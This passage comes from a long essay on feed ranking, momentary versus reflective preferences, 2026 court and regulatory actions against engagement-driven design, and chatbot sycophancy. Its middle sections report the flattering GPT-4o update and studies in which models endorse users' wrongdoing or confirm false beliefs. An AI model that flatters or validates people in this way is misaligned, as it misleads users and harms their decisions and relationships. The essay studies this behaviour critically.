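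This side effect may be smaller on a real platform. About half of the 20 tweets were there because Twitter expected them to attract engagement, so there may have been few polite tweets from the other side to choose from. In a variation, Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, which greatly reduced hostile material without giving people more tweets from their own side.

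The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and judging 20 tweets in a row is tiring. They also answered right after reading each tweet, and might change their answers after a month of using the feed they had asked for. The study is strong evidence that two kinds of momentary preference differ on political tweets, but weaker evidence about what people would endorse on reflection.

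### "Wants", "shoulds" and the watch list

*Human bias in algorithm design*, by Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, offers a general explanation for such disagreements. People often feel torn between what they want now and what they think they should do. A company records what they choose, but not what they planned beforehand or thought of the choice afterwards. Its data therefore contain mostly cases in which people did what they wanted in the moment instead of what they thought they should do, and a model trained on those data recommends more of what people want in the moment.

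The circumstances of a choice can mislead a model in the same way. Morewedge and colleagues compare workers whose pension contributions come out of future pay rises with workers who contribute from their present income. The first group saves more. A model with data from only one group would infer that people like saving or that they do not, depending on the group.

Their best-known example is the Netflix watch list. They write that people fill it with highbrow films but end up streaming the lowbrow ones that the algorithm recommends. For this they cite the study of Quickflix's DVD customers, which found only a small effect and did not examine streaming or recommendations. This behavior is plausible on Netflix, since a viewer can switch to a comedy in seconds, but the study cannot show how common it is.

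Netflix found the same conflict in its own ratings. In 2017 it replaced its five-star scale with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which had drawn about three times as many ratings in a test. Todd Yellin, then a vice-president at Netflix, explained that subscribers would give documentaries five stars and silly films three, yet watch the silly films more often. Netflix concluded that the stars were a poor guide to what subscribers enjoyed, but the pattern could also mean that subscribers were failing to watch what they valued.

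Netflix could be right, because filling a watch list takes little effort and people can use it to record who they would like to be. Someone may sincerely think a film about famine deserves five stars and have good reason not to watch it after a long day at work. Morewedge and colleagues make a similar point about people who value learning about the economy but can manage only sports news in the evening. They also reject replacing behaviour with stated wishes altogether, because people often cannot explain their own preferences.

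An essay in the newsletter Slow Boring contrasts a feed with the author's schoolteacher, who once recommended a three-volume history of government. The teacher was judging which book would help a particular pupil become a better version of himself, whereas a feed predicts what will keep him watching. The essay also suggests that a subscription business cannot survive on guilty pleasures, because people have to decide to pay for it. That is probably true of a newsletter about politics, but Netflix also charges a subscription, and paying a monthly fee does not determine what somebody watches late at night.

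### How much use is a failure of self-control?

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tried to measure unwanted smartphone use. They used an app to record how long about 2,000 Americans spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. Some participants could set themselves daily time limits that they could not simply dismiss on reaching them. They were not paid to set limits, but the limits cut their use by about 16%.

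Other participants were paid $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over 20 days. They were still using the apps less than the comparison group weeks after the payments ended, which suggests that use is partly habit. The three economists fitted a model of temptation and habit to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or about 37 minutes a day for somebody who spends two hours a day on it.

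The 31% estimate depends on more assumptions than the 16% estimate. It relies on a model to estimate how much people would use the apps if they had no temptation to resist, a situation the experiment never created. Voluntary limits probably understate self-control problems, since some people do not realise they have them. Even on the higher estimate, more than two-thirds of the time people spend on social media has some other cause.

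In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Deactivation freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent with family and friends. Their reported well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person past about 4% of the population. They also knew less about the news and were less polarised.

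Morewedge and colleagues note that these people used Facebook 22% less after the experiment, and conclude that some of their earlier use was habitual. Their use still returned to about 78% of its earlier level. The typical user had asked for around $100 to leave for the four weeks. People who had tried living without Facebook valued it somewhat less afterwards, so part of that $100 probably came from misjudging what leaving would be like, but they still wanted to be paid to stay off it.

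A much larger trial found an even smaller benefit. Before the 2020 election, researchers paid about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users to deactivate, some for six weeks and others for only the first week. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) reports that the longer break improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram.

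These averages suggest that social media isn't disastrous for the typical adult, but it could still seriously harm a minority. An average gain of 0.06 would result if nine people in ten felt no different and the tenth improved by 0.6. Deactivation also removes the whole service, including messages from relatives and pages for local clubs, so it cannot isolate the effect of ranking. And each participant left while their friends stayed, so these experiments don't measure the effect of everyone leaving together, which many of the students in the TikTok and Instagram experiment wanted.

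### Experiments that change the ranking

Researchers have to keep people on the service and change only the order of the posts to isolate the effect of ranking. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) did this with Meta's cooperation in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* They switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a newest-first feed for three months around the 2020 election. Those users spent substantially less time on both services, but their hostility towards the other party did not change measurably.

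A more targeted change did have an effect. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that could reorder feeds on X (formerly Twitter) without the platform's permission. It used a language model to identify posts that expressed contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic measures. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, it moved these posts down the feed for some of 1,256 volunteers and up for others. Seeing fewer of them warmed people's feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more cooled them by a similar amount.

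The two results may differ because a newest-first feed still contains recent angry posts from the accounts a person follows, while the extension removed hostile posts from view. Two points is a small change, but it took only ten days. Nobody knows whether it would last or grow.

Newest-first feeds are also a flawed standard of comparison because they can still reflect the effects of earlier ranking. In a 2023 experiment, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned about 5,000 American users to X's ranked or newest-first feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). People who switched to the ranked feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions on several issues, but people who switched away from it did not move back. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after the ranking was turned off.

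Earlier rankings influence which accounts a person follows, a problem that Milli and colleagues also raise about their own study. If Twitter's ranking had already led their participants to follow angrier accounts, the newest-first feed would have been angrier too, and the comparison would have understated the ranking's effect over several years.

Ranking is also not to blame for everything people find objectionable online. Later studies reviewed by Milli and colleagues found that many viewers of extreme YouTube videos arrived through subscriptions or links from other sites, which means they were looking for those videos. Researchers had long suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading people to them step by step.

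None of these experiments measured whether users would, on reflection, choose to keep the changed feed permanently. Companies worry more immediately about competition. Both the Meta experiment and Twitter's own tests found that ranking by engagement keeps people on the service for longer, so a platform that drops it while its rivals keep it risks losing time, and perhaps users, to them. Some changes cause no such loss, as with the angry emoji, but a company can find out only by testing each one.

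### Courts and regulators in 2026

Courts and regulators have begun to treat feed design as a possible cause of harm. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google were negligent in designing features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for Instagram and YouTube, and failed to warn users of the risks. The jury awarded $6 million, according to Scientific American. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported in June that a judge had refused to overturn the verdict. Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). A second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection, when Meta and then Snap settled.

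The verdict concerned harm to one young woman, so it is weak evidence of whether most users would reject their feeds. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) also argues that the science of social media addiction does not support such verdicts. It adds that the plaintiffs' lawyers relabelled editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects to get around the American law that shields platforms from liability for what users publish.

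In August a New Mexico judge ruled that Facebook and Instagram had created a public nuisance by contributing to a crisis in young people's mental health. Volack and Zahn (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court*, report that he found Meta had intentionally used infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommendations. But he did not ban infinite scroll or autoplay. Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* reports the court's reasoning that the whole industry uses these features, so banning them only at Meta could harm the company unreasonably, and that legislators or the executive would have to act.

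Later that month Meta agreed to pay American states up to $17 billion over ten years in a settlement that a federal judge has since approved. The settlement ended the trial before any verdict on the states' allegation that Meta designed its apps to drive compulsive use by children and teenagers. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the terms for users under 18 include a default limit of two hours a day, a block from midnight to 6am, hidden like counts, and the option of a non-personalised feed.

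Under the settlement, only a parent can lift the time limit or the night block, so a parent's judgement replaces the teenager's choice on those two rules. That is easier to defend for a 13-year-old than for an adult. The teenager still chooses which feed to use and may well keep choosing the personalised one.

European regulators have gone further by challenging the ranking itself, for adults as well as children. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, describes a preliminary finding in February that TikTok's infinite scroll could put people into "autopilot mode", much like the second phase of a session in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In July the European Commission made similar accusations against Meta (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*,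 2026). The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented", according to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), which considers the legal basis open to dispute. In November the Commission told TikTok to change its main feed because of a "rabbit hole effect" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). TikTok rejected those findings too.

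Meta replied to the American states that teenagers who meet a restriction on one app move to another. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the settlement allows for this. If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit on Instagram and Facebook will drop from two hours to one, and the night block will start at 10pm instead of midnight.

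## What happens when language models are trained on users' immediate approval?

A news feed chooses among posts that people have already written, but a chatbot writes new answers, so training it on users' approval changes the answers themselves. This matters most when people ask for personal advice, because a pleasing answer about a quarrel or a job can influence what they do next. In April 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave users' approval more influence over one of its models, and it withdrew the new version within days.

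### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had been updating the model, GPT-4o, every few months. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company scores the model's answers during training with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal influences which kinds of answer become more common.

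The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In an example with invented scores, a user says they will quit their job tomorrow without any savings, and the model could give either of two answers.

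| Answer | Primary score | Approval score | Total if approval has 10% of the weight | Total if approval has 40% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the risks | 8 | 5 | 7.7 | 6.8 |
| Praises the user's courage | 6 | 9 | 6.3 | 7.2 |

The flattering answer wins once approval has more than a third of the weight, although neither answer's scores have changed.

Before the launch, OpenAI's usual automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. The company weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and decided to launch the model.

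The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had shown that something was wrong. As well as flattering people, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". That is plausible, but users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have been only part of the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own.

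The episode also doesn't show that people who liked the model later changed their minds. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so if one in a thousand had complained, there would have been 500,000 complaints. Most users may have kept liking the new version, just as most tasters may have kept preferring New Coke. Researchers can better separate these possibilities by randomly assigning people to receive flattering or frank advice.

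### How often models side with the user

Sycophancy includes more than agreeing with false statements. A chatbot can also flatter someone by contradicting them, as when a person writes that they think they did something wrong and the chatbot replies that they did what was right for them.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models included GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, the assistants made by Anthropic and Google. The researchers used three sets of prompts:

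- 3,027 general requests for advice
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, all from cases in which the forum had decided that they were
- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature

On average, the models endorsed the user's behaviour in 51% of the Reddit disputes and 47% of the harmful statements. For the general requests, humans endorsed the action 39% of the time, and Cheng and colleagues report that the models' rate was 48% higher.

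They summarise the three results by saying that models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. They seem to mean percentage points, because 48, 51 and 47 average about 49. The human rate for the Reddit disputes was also zero, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. If they do mean percentage points, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the general requests.

The rates for the general requests and the harmful statements exclude answers that gave no clear verdict. A typical model gave a clear verdict on only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so it endorsed roughly a tenth of the whole set, which is much less than 47% but still a lot of support for forgery and lying.

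The Decoder describes one of the Reddit cases, in which somebody left their rubbish hanging on a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

### Flattering advice about a quarrel

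Cheng and her colleagues then ran three experiments to see how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit disputes. They read a reply that either endorsed this person's behaviour or agreed with the forum that it was wrong. In the third, people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot set up either to endorse or to disapprove of their actions.

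The table shows the estimated effect of getting the endorsing reply instead of the disapproving one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | First imagined dispute (804 people) | Second imagined dispute (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
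| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Willingness to ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants rated endorsing advice more highly than disapproving advice, but it made them less willing to apologise. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read endorsing advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read disapproving advice.

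A company that went by these ratings would choose the endorsing chatbot, however many ratings it collected.

Changing the advice's style or stated author did little to protect people. In the first experiment, warm, human-sounding replies and neutral, machine-like ones had similar effects on people's views of the dispute. In the second, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those told it was an AI thought less of the reply, but it influenced them just as much. Removing a model's gushing language without changing its verdicts would therefore probably not solve the problem.

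The third experiment is the most realistic, but nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts. Some participants may have been in the right, in which case the endorsing chatbot was correct and they had no reason to apologise. The imagined disputes avoid this problem, since the forum had already judged them, but the participants had no real friendship at stake. All three experiments measured what people intended to do, and the researchers did not check who later apologised.

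It is also unclear whether the flattery did harm or the criticism did good. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral group, because they found that people often read neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared an affirming chatbot with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used the affirming chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who had used the neutral one, and they were no worse at considering that person's point of view.

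Those questions differ from the ones Cheng and colleagues asked, so both results can be right. Together they suggest that much of the difference in Cheng's experiments may have come from frank advice persuading people to apologise. Even then, training on approval would be harmful, because it would teach a model to leave out the criticism that helped.

### Three weeks with an affirming chatbot

A single conversation may have little effect on someone who also talks to friends. In their main trial, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks, giving some an affirming, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o and others no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about unwise things they were doing or considering, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help somebody.

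People who used the affirming chatbot felt better after their conversations than people who used the neutral one. They also found the conversations more helpful and felt more understood. But they were less satisfied with their social lives away from the chatbot, which they rated 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends and families. People felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points in the neutral group but only 0.13 points in the affirming group. The smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction.

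The fall in satisfaction is small. If the answers followed a bell curve, the average person in the affirming group would be less satisfied than about 58% of the neutral group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Satisfaction was also one of many outcomes, and the researchers had labelled it exploratory in advance, so other teams need to replicate the result. The affirming chatbot did not change how much time people spent with others, how understood they felt by others or how humble they were about their own opinions. General mood did not differ between users of the three chatbots.

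In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, then chose one to continue with. The affirming version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

Another group, asked in advance what they wanted, put less weight on the quality these users chose. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what they wanted from an adviser, emotional support and reassurance mattered much more to them from a friend or relative than from an AI. Practical information mattered about equally from both.

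The other 45.4% preferred the neutral or the challenging version, so a single chatbot trained on these votes would give them a style they had rejected.

### Advice that people follow without feeling better

A chatbot's influence depends on whether people act on its advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,302 people in the UK. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked participants whether they had followed its advice and measured their well-being again.

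| | Personal advice | Hobbies |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had followed the chatbot's advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| Well-being just after the conversation | Slightly lower than in the hobbies group | |
| Well-being two to three weeks later | No clear difference | |

People followed serious advice about as often as trivial advice. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had done what the chatbot suggested. The researchers judged only 0.09% of the model's messages potentially harmful, and their software replaced these before anybody saw them.

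People who followed the advice reported better well-being than people who did not, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. The difference may come from the kind of person who follows advice. It may also come from participants wanting to please the researchers, since nobody checked whether they had followed the advice.

This trial is weaker evidence against training on approval than it might seem. Luettgau and colleagues did not vary how much the model flattered people. Their overall measure of sycophancy did not predict who followed the advice, though an exploratory analysis linked flattery specifically to following it. Three weeks is also too short to judge most career advice, since someone who starts looking for a better job may feel no happier until they find one. The trial does show that people act on what a chatbot tells them, so a bias in its advice can affect their lives.

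People don't always follow an AI's advice, however. *Tailored to you* (2026), a paper on personalised models, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly. This reluctance offers limited protection against sycophancy, because a flattering answer can come with reasons that sound good.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

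Experiments show what effects flattering advice can have, but not how often people receive it or how they rate it in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied both questions using 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

They looked for signs of disempowerment. By their definition, a person is disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into caring less about nature, or write a public comment for them that misstates their view.

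This definition is close to reflective judgement, since it depends on whether people are well informed and acting on values they hold. But a person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers used a language model to rate each conversation's potential for disempowerment. A conversation had severe potential to distort beliefs if, for example, Claude confirmed a user's delusion that the government was plotting against them.

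Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software.

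The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential had an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings.

Users gave far fewer thumbs-up ratings than average when the transcript showed that they had probably been harmed by acting against their values or adopting value judgements that were not their own. Some had sent a romantic partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then returned to say that they regretted it and that it had not sounded like them. But users still gave above-average ratings when they had probably come to believe something false, and most of them went on believing it.

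The low ratings after regret are not surprising, because the researchers used expressions of regret as one of the signs to find these cases. The high ratings for false beliefs are more informative, because they suggest that even a hindsight rating can be misleading if the person never learns that the advice was wrong. For example, someone who ends a friendship because Claude agreed that the friend was spying on them may be grateful for the advice for years.

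Regret also enters the data only if people express it in the same conversation. If someone sends a message, loses a friend over it and never reopens the chat, the data still include their original thumbs-up but not their regret.

### Other reasons for the high ratings

It would be easy to conclude from these ratings that users prefer to be disempowered, but they could have several other causes.

Most people never rate a conversation, and those who do may not be typical. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people receive flattering advice about a relationship and 1,000 receive frank advice, and that 80% of each group are pleased. In both groups, 10% of the displeased people press thumbs-down. But 10% of the people pleased by flattery press thumbs-up, compared with 5% of those pleased by frankness, perhaps because flattery makes them feel closer to the chatbot. The flattering advice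 then gets 80 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, or 80% approval. The frank advice gets 40 and 20, or 67%, even though it pleased just as many people.

The ratings also apply to whole conversations. A person may press thumbs-up because Claude wrote an excellent letter to their landlord, even if Claude also encouraged a false suspicion about a neighbour in the same conversation.

Above all, nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer. Someone who turns to a chatbot in a crisis may be grateful for almost any reply, including a franker one. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across all subjects, so it does not arise only because people who discuss relationships give higher ratings than people who discuss software. But among users discussing the same subject, some could still give higher ratings than others regardless of the answer.

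Cheng and colleagues filled part of this gap with experiments that assigned replies at random and asked every participant for a rating, so neither self-selection nor differences between users can explain why the endorsing replies scored higher. This is good evidence that affirmation itself raises ratings. However, Sharma's team looked for more than affirmation. They also counted writing someone's messages for them as potential disempowerment if the messages were personal enough, and no experiment here tested whether that raises ratings.

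Some people may also want to hand over a decision, and may be right to do so. A patient often defers to a doctor, and a shy person may be glad of help with wording a difficult message. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring is not harmful in itself, and that the high ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer. To distinguish welcome help from harm, a researcher would have to tell people about any mistakes in the advice and ask them later whether they still endorsed what they had done.

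### Does a reward model learn the same taste?

Developers don't usually train a model on thumbs-up ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

The researchers wrote 3,600 conversations that might tempt a model into a disempowering reply and kept the 360 that did so most reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 possible replies to each. The researchers picked the reply with the highest reward score from a small group of these, then from larger and larger groups. If the reward model tended to give disempowering replies higher scores, the picked replies should have been disempowering more often as the groups grew, because there were more replies to choose from.

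The share of disempowering replies hardly changed. The reward model did not favor them as strongly as the thumbs-up data might suggest, but it did not discourage them either. For comparison, the researchers also simulated a scorer that always rejected disempowering replies when an alternative was available.

It is reassuring that this reward model would not have made Claude much more disempowering, but it would not have corrected the problem either. The test is also limited because the prompts were artificial and the language model that graded the replies sometimes gave different verdicts on replies that seemed alike. We can also learn little from it about the GPT-4o update, in which OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings as a separate training signal.

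### Sycophancy in newer models

Much of this evidence concerns models that companies have since replaced. Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4o and other models of its generation, and Ibrahim's and Luettgau's teams also used GPT-4o. Their results about how people respond to affirmation may well still hold, but how often models affirm people can change with each release.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people had asked Claude what to do in their own lives. An automatic grader looked for signs of sycophancy, such as excessive praise or backing down when a user objected.

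| Conversations | Share with sycophantic behaviour |
|---|---|
| All personal guidance | 9% |
| Relationships | 25% |
| Spirituality | 38% |
| User pushed back against Claude | 18% |
| User did not push back | 9% |

These rates are far below the 51% that Cheng and colleagues found for the Reddit disputes, but they can't be compared directly. In all the disputes, the person was in the wrong, so every endorsement was a mistake. Many people who ask Claude for guidance have sensible plans, and agreeing with them is not sycophantic. The grader was also a Claude model, so it might miss faults it shares with the model it graded.

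Users may cause sycophancy themselves when they push back. A person who dislikes Claude's first answer can object or add details that favour their side, which leaves Claude with only one side of the story. In relationship conversations, 21% of people pushed back, compared with an average of 15% in other areas.

Anthropic used these patterns to write practice conversations about relationships for training its next models. It then gave the new models real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic, and asked them to continue. This is a hard test because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have said before. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and it also improved in other areas. Many things changed between the two models, so Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement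 came from the new training. Anthropic has since released newer models, so these figures may be out of date.

Such improvements give some reason for optimism, although Cheng and colleagues argue that market forces alone are unlikely to reduce sycophancy, since people prefer it and return for more. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update within days, and Anthropic chose to train against sycophancy, so complaints and concern for a company's reputation evidently have some effect. They probably work best against obvious flattery, like that of the GPT-4o update, because users notice it. Few people will complain about a chatbot that calmly agrees that their sister was unreasonable, and participants in Cheng's experiments often described the endorsing replies as "objective" or "fair".

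Reducing a model's sycophancy may also lower its ratings. In *When AI Gives Advice*, published in December 2025, experts compared advice from language models with the most popular advice on Reddit. They ranked the models' advice higher overall and for effectiveness and warmth, so a model that affirms people too readily can still give better advice than Reddit users. But they also preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. The two models differ in many ways, so this doesn't prove that GPT-5 was rated lower because it was less sycophantic. Still, a developer who looked only at the other ratings would have gone back to the more sycophantic model.

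## When should a person's reflective judgement outweigh the choice they made?

A developer who trains a chatbot to flatter less gives many users answers they like less. The developer can defend this by saying that those users would approve if they thought it over. A company that turns off autoplay or a government that taxes sugary drinks can make the same defence. It works only if people's considered judgements are a better guide to their welfare than their choices.

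### The case for reflection

The argument has three premises:

- Some choices rest on mistakes or impulse.
- People themselves disown some of those choices.
- What is good for a person depends on what they would endorse if they were calm and knew the relevant facts.

If all three claims are true, giving people what they choose can leave them worse off by their own standards. There is good evidence that people make such choices and disown them. Office workers in Amsterdam abandoned their plans to eat fruit, and some South African households risked losing a grocery discount to make themselves shop more healthily. The claim about what is good for a person is philosophical, and its defenders disagree about what counts as reflection.

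In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to act on that desire. Frankfurt called a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. Another addict might take the same drug and be content to want it. The two would look the same in purchase records, but only the first is acting on a desire he rejects. Frankfurt was writing about free will, not welfare. Another philosopher, Gary Watson, asked why a second-order desire should have special authority when it is just one more desire.

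The economist John Harsanyi defined a person's "true" preferences as those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. He also excluded malicious preferences, such as sadism and envy, from his measure of social welfare. This exclusion goes beyond correcting mistakes, since a well-informed person can still be spiteful.

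*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains a theorem of Harsanyi's about combining people's preferences. The theorem applies if everyone, including the planner, ranks risky options consistently and holds the same beliefs, and if the planner prefers one option to another whenever everyone else does. The planner's score for an outcome must then be a weighted sum of everyone else's scores. The theorem supports adding up welfare but does not settle whether to add momentary scores or reflective ones.

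Peter Railton, another philosopher, imagined a person being advised by a better-informed version of himself. In a passage quoted in Adler's *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (2016), Railton gives an ordinary person, A, complete knowledge of himself and his situation and unlimited powers of imagination. He then asks this improved person, A+, what he would want A to want if he were in A's position. In one of Railton's examples, a sick traveller craves milk without realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. His better-informed self would want him to drink clear fluids. What A+ wants for himself doesn't matter. He has no use for a beginner's course in statistics, for example, but might well want A to take one.

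The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought the idea into public policy with their book *Nudge* (2008). They recommend presenting options in ways that make people better off "as judged by themselves". They describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Sugden (2017) objects that the book switches between two interpretations of "as judged by themselves", and would have been less persuasive if it had kept to one. It matters, for example, whether "judged" refers to opinions people have actually expressed or to opinions they would reach under ideal conditions.

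Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, proposed the most ambitious version in 2004. He suggested that a very powerful AI should aim at humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, so far as those wishes agree. Unlike Railton's adviser, who speaks for one person, this proposal has to combine everyone's wishes, which could be hard. Adler studied how to combine the moral views of idealised advisers and found that, if they might disagree in any way at all, unanimity is the only rule that meets a few plausible conditions, such as treating them equally. With billions of advisers, such a rule might seldom give an answer.

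### Is there a consistent judge inside each person?

These proposals assume that informed and careful thought would usually give a definite answer. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, deny this. In an experiment they describe, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others owned the mug and could sell it. The typical value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the owners. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but that does not show which of the two prices is mistaken.

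They then imagine Joe, who picks whichever of cake or fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. A second character, SuperReasoner, has the same feelings as Joe but perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. He knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but no formula determines how much enjoyment a given improvement in health is worth. If he has no decisive reason to choose either, he makes no error by taking whichever is more prominent. Removing Joe's mistakes would therefore not uncover a hidden preference for fruit.

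Infante and his co-authors criticise many economists for implicitly picturing a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The forward-looking self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a feed is open to a similar criticism.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose work Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden had criticised, replied that nobody has to believe in an inner rational agent. Suppose a woman cares about her health, knows that sugar binges damage it and regrets each one. Her own goals and beliefs are enough to show that the binges are mistakes. In their response, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), the three critics acknowledge that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they had attacked.

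Hausman's reply is convincing for the woman who binges, but it doesn't help with Joe, who regrets neither dessert. Infante and colleagues also accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial, such as a household paying more than it needs to when energy companies sell an identical product at different prices. Reflection therefore seems to give a clear answer in some cases and none in others.

Sunstein (2017) accepts in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'* that his test can leave several options open. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes his example of Mary, who is automatically enrolled in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She likes it and doesn't want to switch. If she had started with an expensive plan instead, she would have liked that one too. She would approve of either default, so whoever sets it needs another reason for choosing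 between them.

Sugden would judge an arrangement by the opportunities it gives people to get whatever they may want, even if their wants change or conflict, and would stop looking for hidden preferences. In *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, Collins describes this as an attempt to replace utilitarianism, the view that policy should maximise total welfare, with contractarianism, which looks for arrangements that each person could agree to.

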